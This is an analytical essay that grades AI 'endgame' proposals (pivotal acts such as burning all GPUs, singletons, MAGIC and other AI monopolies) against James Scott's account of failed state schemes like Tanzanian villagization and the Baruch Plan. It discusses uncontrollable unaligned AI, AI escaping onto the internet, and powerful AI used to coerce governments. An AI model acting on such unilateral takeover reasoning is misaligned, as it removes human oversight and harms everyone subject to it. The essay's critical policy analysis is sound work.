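# Pivotal acts, singletons and AI monopolies compared with the failed schemes in James Scott's Seeing Like a State

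## Scott's account of failed schemes and how to test an AI plan against it

Some proposals for surviving the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence specify in advance how the world would be arranged during the transition. In a "pivotal act", a single team would use the first such system to stop every other project. Other proposals would give one international body a monopoly on building AI above a set level, or have a national government take over the work. The far end of the range is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. All of these can be called "designed endgames". Under each of them, a small number of people would plan for everybody else, which was tried many times in the twentieth century.

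James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is one of the most influential accounts of how such attempts went wrong. Scott, who taught at Yale, began by asking why states so often treat nomads, herders and slash-and-burn farmers as enemies and keep trying to settle them. The more he studied the settlement schemes, the more they seemed to him to be ways of making people easier to count, tax and conscript. This led him to ask why schemes sincerely meant to improve lives had destroyed them, which he found harder to understand than the harm done by ethnic or religious violence. He had in mind China's Great Leap Forward, Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of peasants in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia, along with less deadly disappointments such as Brasília, the planned capital of Brazil.

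### Four elements of a disaster

Scott traces the worst cases to a combination of four elements, and he holds that a full-fledged disaster needs all of them.

Scott begins with the administrative ordering of nature and society. Before officials can tax people or send them a doctor, they have to know who and where those people are, and local custom rarely helps an outsider find out. Scott gives an example in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online symposium on his work. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road. People in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. Residents manage with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher could not, so the road is Route 77 on state maps. The number makes the road legible, Scott's term for something simplified and recorded so that a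 central authority can see, count and control it.

Route 77 harmed nobody, but legibility has larger effects when officials go from recording a thing to remaking it. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first estimated how much timber the princely forests held. They then replanted the forests in straight rows of a single species, all of one age, because this made them easier to measure, manage and fell. These produced timber steadily and cheaply for nearly a century. After that, the soil built up by the old forest became depleted, disease and storms did more damage, and growth fell steeply.

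The desire to remake things on this scale came from what Scott calls high modernism, a "muscle-bound" confidence in scientific and technical progress and in the rational design of social life from above. Scott distinguishes this from science. High modernists took it on faith that a layout would work if it had worked elsewhere or merely looked orderly, and they seldom checked. Their faith also served the interests of planners, engineers and officials, because it put them in charge. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the book's third chapter, lists some high modernists: Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the Shah of Iran, Robert McNamara, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, and David Lilienthal, who helped run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a vast American scheme of dams and regional development. On this view, expert knowledge yields a single best answer, so people who disagree with it must be educated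 or pushed aside, and politics mostly gets in the way.

The remaining two elements belong closely together. One is an authoritarian state, willing and able to put its full coercive power behind the design. The other is a prostrate civil society, meaning a population that has lost the means to resist. Wars, revolutions and economic collapse tend to produce both at once. In Scott's summary, legibility supplies the capacity for large-scale social engineering, high modernism the desire, the authoritarian state the determination to act on that desire, and the incapacitated society the level ground on which to build. (In the third chapter he counts three elements, folding the administrative ordering into high modernism. Not much hangs on the difference, but it does suggest that the list is a way of sorting cases and nothing as exact as a set of measured variables.)

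### Why the plans did not work

The four elements don't explain why the schemes failed, since a strong state with a confident plan and no opposition might have succeeded. Scott has a separate argument about what any plan leaves out, and his favorite example is the work-to-rule strike. When Parisian taxi drivers want to pressure the city over fees or regulations, they sometimes bring central Paris to a standstill by obeying every article of the traffic code. Traffic normally moves because drivers have developed many habits that the code omits, some of which it forbids. The written rules depend on these habits, and enforcing the rules would not create them.

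Scott calls the knowledge behind such practice metis, a Greek word he uses for practical know-how that people gain from experience in a particular setting and can hardly write down as rules. A planned village needs it as much as traffic does. When planners make no allowance for metis, people supply it unofficially. Brasília, for example, soon had an unplanned counterpart, where construction workers and migrants lived because the official city needed their labor but had left out housing for them. If planners suppress these unofficial solutions too, the scheme fails the people it was supposed to serve and eventually its designers. The argument concerns what planners can know, so it applies even to honest and kindly ones.

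### Compulsory villagization in Tanzania

Tanzania is a useful case because it is comparatively mild, yet Scott still finds the whole pattern there. Nyerere's government was more legitimate than the colonial one before it, the state was weak, and the stated aim was to bring people schools, clinics and clean water.

At independence about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered, farming for subsistence or herding, largely out of reach of tax collectors and agricultural officers. Moving them into villages would make them legible to the state. Administrators liked to place the new settlements along main roads, where officials could easily reach and monitor them, and to set the houses in straight lines. A family might have to take its house down and rebuild it fifty feet away to fit the surveyor's line.

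The high-modernist part was a package that Nyerere thought could not be split up. He told parliament in 1962 that without villages there could be no tractors, schools, hospitals or clean water. Like the colonial government before him and the World Bank at the time, he assumed that farmers' own methods were backward. For example, Tanzanian farmers commonly grew coffee among bananas and beans. Extension officers told them to grow it alone, in properly spaced rows, although evidence was already mounting that some mixed planting was productive.

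For some years Nyerere insisted that nobody should have to move against their will, but in December 1973 he made living in villages compulsory. The militia and the army supplied transport and enforced the order, and officials announced that famine relief would go only to those who moved peacefully. In many places the authorities burned the old houses so that no one could return. Planning teams had one day for each village in Dodoma, a dry region where the government had rehearsed the operation in 1970, and even less time in the national campaign.

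Little organized opposition remained by then. The Ruvuma Development Association, a group of fifteen communal villages that young party militants had begun founding in 1960, closely followed the rural socialism that Nyerere preached, and he had held up one of its villages as a model. But when the authorities ordered every family to grow an acre of fire-cured tobacco, the villagers protested openly because they thought the crop laborious and unprofitable. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its assets. During the later campaign, officials used village meetings to give instructions and scold people.

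The number of people who moved is uncertain. Scott puts it at 5 million or more. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) reports estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the rural population went into the villages. Nyerere announced that some 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages and that about 70 percent of Tanzanians had moved home in roughly three years. His figures are probably somewhat too high, because officials in a few regions relabeled existing settlements as planned villages, and officials' careers everywhere depended on the numbers they reported to their superiors.

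Around 60 percent of the new villages stood on semiarid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to any workable plot. Between 1973 and 1975 Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food. The imports cost 1.2 billion shillings, which Nyerere reckoned would have bought every family a cow. Drought in the same period must account for part of that cost, so the total overstates the damage done by the policy alone. Scott argues that haste and brutality made the failure worse but were not its root cause. Even with more time and gentler methods, he argues, the state could not have gathered what farmers knew about their own soils, floods and pests. He notes that officials largely spared wealthy districts such as Kilimanjaro, partly because the state needed the export earnings of farmers there. Elsewhere people limited the damage by running away, smuggling and working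 slowly on the communal fields.

Not every historian of Tanzania accepts this account. Lal (2014), in *Self reliance and the state*, criticizes accounts that blame the failings of Nyerere's villages on general features of the modern developmental state, and connects those accounts with a growing suspicion of national states as such. This is a fair warning for anyone using Tanzania as a template. Treating it as one instance of a type allows comparison, but also makes it easy to stop asking why this government acted as it did in those years.

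### What Scott does not claim

Scott objects to planning that excludes local knowledge. He denies any blanket objection to bureaucratic planning, or even to high modernism, though readers often take the book for a case against planning in general. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, writes that any economist will see in it the final stage of the long fight against central planning by Friedrich Hayek's Austrian school. But Scott says his charges against a certain kind of state are no argument for the free markets of Hayek and Milton Friedman, because large-scale capitalism flattens local variety too, except that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable.

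Scott does not object to legibility in itself. He considers it as vital to welfare and freedom as it is to the designs of a despot, and relief for the poor depends on it. High modernism, too, could spur reform in parliamentary countries where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. *Authoritarian High Modernism* gives three reasons why liberal democracies escaped the worst. People there believed in a private sphere that officials should leave alone. They also had a private economy and a theory that it was too complex for anyone to direct in detail. Finally, they had working representative institutions, which Scott thinks were by far the most important barrier. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a free press and elections prevent famines, since they make hunger public and give politicians a reason to act on it. Scott concedes in the same chapter that his portrait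 of high modernists is in one respect "grossly unfair", because nineteenth-century public-health engineers did have knowledge that could save millions, and prejudice and vested interests did stand in their way.

Scott thinks central direction suits some jobs best, including space exploration, flood control, aircraft manufacture and epidemic control. He uses crops to show how this depends on the task. Soviet collective farms were reasonably good at growing wheat, which is sturdy, stores well and tolerates some abuse. They were bad at growing fruit and vegetables, and left them mostly to households with small private plots. Raspberries, for example, need yearly pruning, several pickings by hand and quick, delicate handling. As far as the literature on his book shows, nobody has asked whether supervising AI development is more like growing wheat or raspberries, and Scott gives no rule for telling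 in advance.

### The four-feature test

The scale below is for grading how closely a scheme matches Scott's pattern. Its four features are imposed legibility, a confident master plan, concentrated authority and sidelined local actors. Scott did not provide a scale or discuss AI plans, so the scale adapts his account and the gradings of AI plans extend his argument.

| Feature | Strong | Partial | Absent |
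|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed legibility | A central body rearranges people or activities so that it can monitor them, and penalizes whatever stays off the record | The body records what it finds, or rearranges it with the agreement of those concerned | The people doing the work keep the information, and nobody needs a central view of it |
| Confident master plan | The designers fix the final arrangement beforehand, and no result along the way could make them drop it | The designers fix the goal but go by stages, and a bad result changes the next stage | The parties agree on a procedure and leave the outcome open |
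| Concentrated authority | One body decides and can compel, and nobody can overrule it | One body decides, but courts, voters, legislatures or member states can stop it | Several independent bodies have to agree before anything happens |
| Sidelined local actors | Those affected cannot resist, and the planners ignore what they know | They can resist but the planners ignore their knowledge, or the planners consult them but they cannot refuse | They can refuse, and the plan draws on their know-how |

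The grades describe what happens in practice, because constitutions and planning documents are a poor guide to it. Tanzania had a parliament, but a member who sided with a protesting village in Dodoma was barred from running again and put under surveillance. A check that weak does not lower the grade for concentrated authority from strong to partial. Pilot projects also have to be judged by how they work in practice. Tanzania ran many in the 1960s, which was in principle a sensible way to learn, but one influential pilot with three hundred settlers acquired nine tractors, four bulldozers and a staff of administrators and specialists, so nobody could learn from its harvests how an ordinary village would fare. A staged plan is graded "partial" only if one of the stages could go badly and the planners would then change course.

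The fourth feature combines the prostrate civil society, which is part of Scott's recipe for disaster, with the loss of metis, which is part of his explanation of failure. They are combined because they usually concern the same people. The farmer who would have objected that a village site was far from water was also the person who knew it was. Refusing, haggling and complaining are among the main ways in which practical knowledge reaches planners who never asked for it, so a government that silences its critics also loses that knowledge. Sen's argument about famine has the same structure. But either problem can occur without the other. A ministry may consult experienced people at length and leave them no power to refuse, while a strong trade union may block a plan made by people who never listened to what its members say about the work. A plan can therefore be rated "partial" in the table's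 last row for either of two reasons.

### Weights and cautions

There is a good case against giving the four features equal weight. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's list to blaming the worst wildfires on overgrown brush, a long dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist. It treats authoritarianism as the arsonist and argues that a book that dwells on legibility and high modernism has its emphasis wrong. Scott partly agrees, since he says the first two features become potentially lethal only when combined with an authoritarian state.

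Unchecked power does not explain everything, however. Just after the Second World War, the British colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever set out to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) to grow peanuts. They relied on general figures for tractor hours and fertilizer, and allowed nine weeks to survey the land, much of it from the air. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the acreage and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown. The colonial government could have used coercion, but the scheme deliberately bypassed African smallholders instead of forcing them to take part. It is remembered in development circles as a legendary blunder, but it did far less harm than the worst human tragedies Scott describes. Together with villagization, it suggests that plans fail because of ignorance of local conditions, and that unchecked power largely determines how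 many people the failure hurts. If the worry is catastrophe, then, concentrated authority and sidelined local actors should count for more than legibility and confident design. A plan that is strong only on those last two features is closer to routine tax administration than to Soviet collectivization.

A more basic difficulty is that Scott chose failures as his cases. Paul Seabright raised this objection in his 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books. He describes a couple with no experience of winemaking who bought land in the Languedoc in the early 1970s, followed the textbook advice of two professors, and produced a wine that critics compared with Château Lafite. He says nobody who hears the beginning of the story expects it to end well, and he thinks Scott's book relies on this bias. He also complains that Scott uses "failure" to mean different things in different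 chapters. Scientific agriculture has had unforeseen problems and has fallen short of its enthusiasts' hopes, but that is very different from Soviet collectivization, a policy the world would have been better off without. Seabright is somewhat unfair to Scott, who does briefly acknowledge the successes of agronomy. But he seems right about selection, because a collection of disasters cannot show how often the same four features have accompanied success.

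Scott calls the four elements necessary for a full-fledged disaster. If he is right, a plan that lacks one of them should not end in that kind of disaster, but a plan that has all four may or may not. In one place he makes a stronger claim, that authoritarian schemes "inevitably fail" when they exclude local knowledge, but he supports it with the same hand-picked cases. A close resemblance between an AI plan and the Tanzanian villages is therefore a warning rather than a forecast, and a reason to ask what the plan's designers know that Nyerere's planners did not.

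### AGI, alignment and compute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all of it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They adjust it repeatedly until it does well on some measure, but it can do well on that measure and still behave in ways nobody wanted once it is in use.

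Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers count it in chips or in operations, usually FLOPs (single floating-point calculations). Training the largest systems takes large numbers of specialized chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so compute is much easier to count than ideas or software.

Designed endgames are a response to a fear about what happens if alignment fails in a system more capable than any human. Its builders might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and the harm would spread beyond their laboratory and their country. Everyone's safety would then depend on the least careful project. A cautious developer gains little from its caution if a reckless competitor builds such a system first, so it has a reason to hurry too. Researchers disagree a great deal about how likely any of this is. To those who take it seriously, persuading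 the projects one at a time looks like a poor safeguard because a single refusal would undo it, and some of them have looked for an arrangement that gives somebody the power to stop all the rest.

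## Pivotal acts by a single AI team

The simplest arrangement of that kind is the pivotal act, in which one team stops all the others without government help. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless something stops its development.

### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped create. It reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers have a motive to stretch the term, so the definition is deliberately strict enough to rule out indirect arguments. For example, someone who wants a grant for AI safety might write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots, and argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries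 more hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

It compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for fatal ones. The dealing continues until an ace appears, however many harmless cards come up first. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, or one that cured cancer, would be very welcome but would not be pivotal.

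Until November 2021 the entry also counted disasters as pivotal, including an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion when people asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. The problem came up in the discussion of a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. *Pivotal Acts*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, dates the debate to 15 November 2021. The next day a participant rewrote the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then the entry has defined pivotal acts as good events and called the bad ones "existential catastrophes".

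Even the narrowed definition includes acts other than one team stopping the rest. For example, raising some people's intelligence far above that of anyone now alive would qualify, although it would not stop any other team. A world government with a powerful monitoring regime is only a borderline case. Few people seem to have noticed these details. The forum member Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, thought that most people had learned the term from context, without reading the entry, after it began to spread in 2020. In the arguments that followed, people usually used the term to mean a single actor stopping every dangerous rival, which is the meaning worth comparing with Scott's failed schemes.

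### The argument for acting alone

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives the case for such an act as part of a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. It comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An unaligned AI operating at a dangerous level of ability would kill everyone, so its builders would have no second try.
2. Once one developer can build such a system, others soon can. Yudkowsky's estimate is that five more will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can.
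3. Nobody can stop all of them by ordinary means. If the powerful developers hold back together, they only gain time, unless chips and algorithms both stop improving everywhere.
4. An AI that is too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them.
5. Therefore the first team has to align a dangerously powerful AI and use it to stop the others while it is still ahead.

The case for a pivotal act depends mostly on the claim that unaligned AI would kill everyone, and many people who have thought about that claim remain unconvinced. A Lawfare review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called the book's central thesis unproven and said that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions.

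The time that rivals need to catch up matters almost as much. Yudkowsky gives two years as one figure, but elsewhere in the list he mentions six months, one year and three years. A team with a three-year lead could spend much of it persuading governments, which a team with six months probably could not do, so the case for acting alone is much stronger when the lead is short.

Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act because people have looked for one that could and failed. He adds that there is no reason to expect one to exist, since anything that can stop every AI project on Earth must have great power over the world. This seems right for machines, but a treaty could also stop every project, without any AI. The argument excludes treaties only on the assumption that governments and companies will not agree to one, so it depends on a judgement about politics as well as computers.

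### Burning chips and copying minds

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", the specialized chips used to train large AI systems. He says he would not do it, because the AI would have to search the whole open world for chips, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power a team would need. It also lets him truthfully tell anyone who is shocked that he does not advocate it. He believes that every real candidate lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can defend publicly without losing standing. In the 2021 discussion he said that he could see an easier pivotal act, and a reader asked whether he had any plan for telling the people who ought to know about it. The public debate has therefore been about an example he would not carry out, and outsiders cannot judge whether the act he had in mind shares its faults.

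The team in the example must know that its AI is aligned before using it at full strength, since, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs. It must also know which machines matter. Readers objected that other processors can do much of the same work and that chip designers would adapt. They also pointed out that businesses use computers to run their supply chains, so the damage to the economy would grow with the number of computers destroyed. One answer was that a team with such an AI could make further moves if it needed to, but the plan would then be a series of acts instead of a single one.

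Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI and generally gives his own views in these debates, prefers an example that destroys less. The team would use its AI to develop whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain accurate enough to think as that person does. It would then run thousands of copies of its best thinkers at very high speed. Bensinger thinks the copies could plausibly keep track of AI projects around the world and intervene locally before any of them became dangerous. Arbital has an earlier version with fifty emulated researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 27 years of thought in a day. They would use the time to work out how to align an AI safely, rather than to monitor other projects, and they might still fail.

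This plan requires the team to know less about chips and more about people. The team has to be sure that the simulations are faithful and that it has chosen the right minds to copy. Thousands of copies of a few people would probably share the same blind spots. Extra thinking time is also a poor substitute for what Scott calls metis. The copies could think for centuries without learning what an engineer on the other side of the world had noticed about her own system and never written down.

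### What the intention does to a team

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he rejects the conclusion that one team should shut its rivals down by force. In the first of two posts in 2022, he asked how merely intending to do this affects an organization, perhaps years before it could act. By force he meant violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to, even if nobody gets hurt.

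Critch predicted that such a team would find it hard to work with anyone else in good faith, and that other institutions would learn to avoid it. It would have to recruit people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As it grew and its members knew each other less well, they would begin to distrust one another too. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch considers the problem facing the company's chief executive, who would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with a thumb drive and use the AI to impose a private idea of the greater good.

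The team's intention would also leak, for instance when staff changed jobs. Rival developers would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would hurry to build powerful AI first. If the team still won, it would feel pressure to use its AI at once, before anyone could interfere. In its haste, it might cause the disaster it had meant to prevent.

Critch supports these predictions with general reasoning about how people behave and does not describe a laboratory where they came true. He wrote that the successful laboratories (he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, though he had met at least a dozen people who did and were not joking. The prediction about racing is the most damaging to Yudkowsky's argument, because a team that plans to disable its rivals gives them a reason to speed up and shorten the lead its plan relies on.

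Critch also points out that even if somebody has to stop the dangerous projects, it does not follow that the first team has to do it with its own AI. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential people who have no stake in the race and had not believed such things were possible, and those people can help bring in regulation.

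One reader answered that supporters of pivotal acts had not overlooked this but expected the outsiders to stay unmoved. The reader added that saying what "humanity should" do is not a plan if nobody can get humanity to listen. That is a reasonable reply, and it shifts the dispute to whether evidence can move governments in time. This is a question of fact, and neither side could point to much in 2022 that would settle it.

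Critch still thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or a country developing AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build those tools themselves. The tools would alarm other developers less if they belonged to somebody who was not competing with them.

### Pivotal processes

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions, rather than a single actor, make a large change that leaves the world safer, each taking separate steps. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices in many places can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed a part of it, but a pivotal act if one institution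 imposed it on the world.

He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, but he draws the opposite lesson, that the danger of entrusting so much power to a single actor is a reason not to try. A process can change the world piece by piece, and it does not raise fears that a few people are secretly planning to change it all at once. He admits that a process would involve many coordination problems and does not claim that humanity will solve them.

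Yudkowsky replied by asking how much more secure the internet would have to be, who would run the world dictatorship that operated the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such proposals are, and that vague ones sound gentler only because they leave out the frightening parts. Another reader asked, more practically, whether a device in the United States that detected a rogue AI in China or Russia would act there, and what would happen if it was wrong.

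These questions do expose a weakness in the example. On the four-feature scale, a process in which several independent bodies have to agree has no concentrated authority, which is a large improvement on a single team. But dividing the work among many companies and states does not by itself bring in the other people whose machines they would watch. Someone in a country that never joined could find a foreign network inspecting her computer and switching it off, and it would make little difference to her how many institutions had agreed to this. Critch had asked readers to set aside whether his example would be sufficient, so it is a little unfair to treat it as a finished design.

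Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes and said people should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed, but he objected to the suggestion that decent people should shun the very idea of a pivotal act. He argued that if an act turned out to be necessary, a community that had refused to discuss it would have to improvise at the last minute. He also worried that adding more actors would make a plan's faults harder to see and encourage design by committee, with delays that a careful team would not have time for.

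Bensinger also distinguished between making a project safer and making the world safer. A rule may prevent a project from doing harm and still leave the world worse off. In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the American drug regulator blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did far more damage than faulty tests would have. The comparison is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that doing nothing is safe, but it depends on Bensinger's belief that a world without a pivotal act is very likely to end in extinction. A reader who thinks extinction is less likely would give more weight to caution.

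One of his critics in these threads expected pivotal acts to be the solution in only about 2 to 5 percent of cases. He compared the problem to making a nuclear power station safe. An armed team could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nearly all of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from leading to another. Bensinger thought such heuristics were too general for something as new as AGI. This resembles Scott's disagreement with the planners he criticized, since it concerns whether people can make a complicated system safe with one well-designed action.

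### From private act to public law

Yudkowsky has since put his hopes in governments. His 2023 article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for shutting down all large GPU clusters and capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) goes further and mentions a draft treaty by his organization that would put the most powerful chips under international supervision.

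Eliezer Yudkowsky once had little faith in laws to delay AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an earlier interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet already full of computers. He also imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where experts could work on AGI without publishing anything that might hasten the end of the world.

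Much of the 2026 essay explains why individual violence against AI companies would be useless as well as wrong. Yudkowsky writes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He argues that only a universal ban could work, and he wants its force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". That force includes conventional airstrikes by the treaty's members on an illegal data center if diplomacy fails.

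This argument does not refute the case for a pivotal act, because a team that could stop every project at once would do far more than shut down 5 percent of research. Yudkowsky still holds that only a worldwide halt would be enough. His position has changed on who would carry it out and whether the people subject to it would know the rules beforehand.

The essay also offers a small piece of evidence for Critch. Some people had asked Yudkowsky about a proposed national ban on new data centers, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added limits on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that he had plausibly had some effect, and said that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he had once believed. One amended proposal falls far short of a worldwide ban, but the case for acting alone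 rested on the assumption that nobody would have this kind of influence on outsiders.

Other people share the aim but avoid the phrase "pivotal act". One alignment researcher prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the defense would take. Such a system would still require an aligned AI powerful enough to be part of it.

### How closely the act fits Scott's pattern

Of the four features, a pivotal act scores high on concentrated authority almost by definition, because one team decides and nobody can overrule it afterwards. Yudkowsky himself remarked in 2021 that a system able to find and destroy GPUs all over the world could probably destroy other things too, or credibly threaten to. The ability to stop every AI project would therefore come with the ability to coerce governments.

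The act also closely resembles Scott's schemes in sidelining local actors. Other developers and the owners of the hardware have no say, and the team cannot ask them what their machines are for without alerting them to the plan. Tanzanian villagers could resist by running away or working slowly, but the owner of a burned data center could not resist by withholding hardware that had already been destroyed.

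The confident master plan is harder to grade because Yudkowsky is not a confident planner. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not think present methods can achieve even that. But a team that burned all the GPUs could neither run a realistic trial nor correct the plan after a failure, so it would have to trust its design as completely as Nyerere trusted his plan for villages. The GPU plan is therefore a strong match for this feature. Using emulated minds to watch rivals would be a partial match, provided that the watchers could change their methods when something went wrong.

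The actor is very different from those in Scott's cases, however. Nyerere had a ruling party, a militia and an army, whereas a pivotal act needs only a small private group. The group's AI would have to provide the coercive power of a state and leave everybody else unable to resist. One reader of Critch's first post described this as a trade-off, in which a team with more technical ability needs less political ability. The group would also be subject to some government's laws until it acted. When another reader predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team and seize its AI, Yudkowsky conceded that he could not see how any team would realistically get into a position to act. He did not expect the owners of the big AI companies or their governments to go along with it knowingly. He found it easier to imagine a secret team inside a company, or an emergency pact with a small country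 such as Singapore. Ordinary law can therefore check the plan, but only if the authorities find out before the group acts.

A pivotal act also has a different purpose. It is supposed to prevent one thing and leave the rest of life alone, whereas Scott's planners wanted to change how people lived. Because of this, and because it would act mostly on hardware, Scott's argument may not fully apply to it. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay from the same circle, explicitly proposes ending the period of acute danger first and waiting until the time pressure has gone before making any lasting decisions about the future, which Nyerere never offered to do. But somebody would have to keep control of the AI in the meantime, and in the simplest version of the plan that would be the team that had just used it.

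## A single international project with a monopoly on advanced AI

An international project would give that control to a body that many governments share. They would set it up openly, by treaty, and everyone outside it would have to stop building the most advanced AI. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, and the questions that divided governments then still arise in proposals for AI.

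### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, authorized a committee to study the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, his under secretary, chaired it with David Lilienthal, whom Scott lists as a high modernist. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal of the period.

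The consultants thought that inspecting other countries' work could never be enough. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run every mine, refinery and plant producing fissionable material. Nobody else would be allowed to do atomic work with military uses. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Once the authority existed, the United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in phases.

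Two parts of the design do not fit well with the picture of Lilienthal as a typical high modernist. The authority would spread its plants over many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed. It would also do its own research, for a reason Scott would have approved of. People who only policed the work would not know enough to recognize threats as they arose, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report.

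Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing, which was supposed to make bomb material harmless, is technically impossible, although people believed in it at the time. A working authority might therefore have supplied countries with usable bomb material while believing it was safe. The plan relied on this mistake even though the planners included some of the best-informed people in the world on the subject.

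Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version in June 1946. His plan left most mining and refining to private industry. No permanent member of the Security Council would have a veto on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn Soviet secrets first and could then withdraw having given up very little.

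A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Unlike the American plan, it would not have put the dangerous technology under a single owner. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

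Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Other writers draw narrower lessons. *Cold War to Code War* emphasizes governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It was written by ControlAI, a campaign group that published its own plan for AI, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) points out that the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, brought in partial controls, which suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly.

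The history of the Baruch Plan is evidence of how hard it is to get such a plan accepted. We can learn almost nothing from it about how a monopoly would behave, because the proposed authority was never set up. For the same reason, the plan can't be counted as one of Scott's disasters or as a counterexample to his argument.

The comparison with AI is also rough. Governments owned nearly all atomic technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies build most AI and sell it throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but they see no similar limit for AI. If they are right, members of an AI monopoly would be more tempted to cheat than members of an atomic one.

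### MAGIC and "CERN for AI"

The AI proposals differ in who may build advanced AI, who votes, who owns the result, what happens to outsiders, and how the arrangement ends.

The proposal most similar to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that it be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a single secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Everywhere else, governments would forbid training runs above a compute limit (the suggested figure is 10<sup>24</sup> operations), and cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs. Countries that refused to sign or broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

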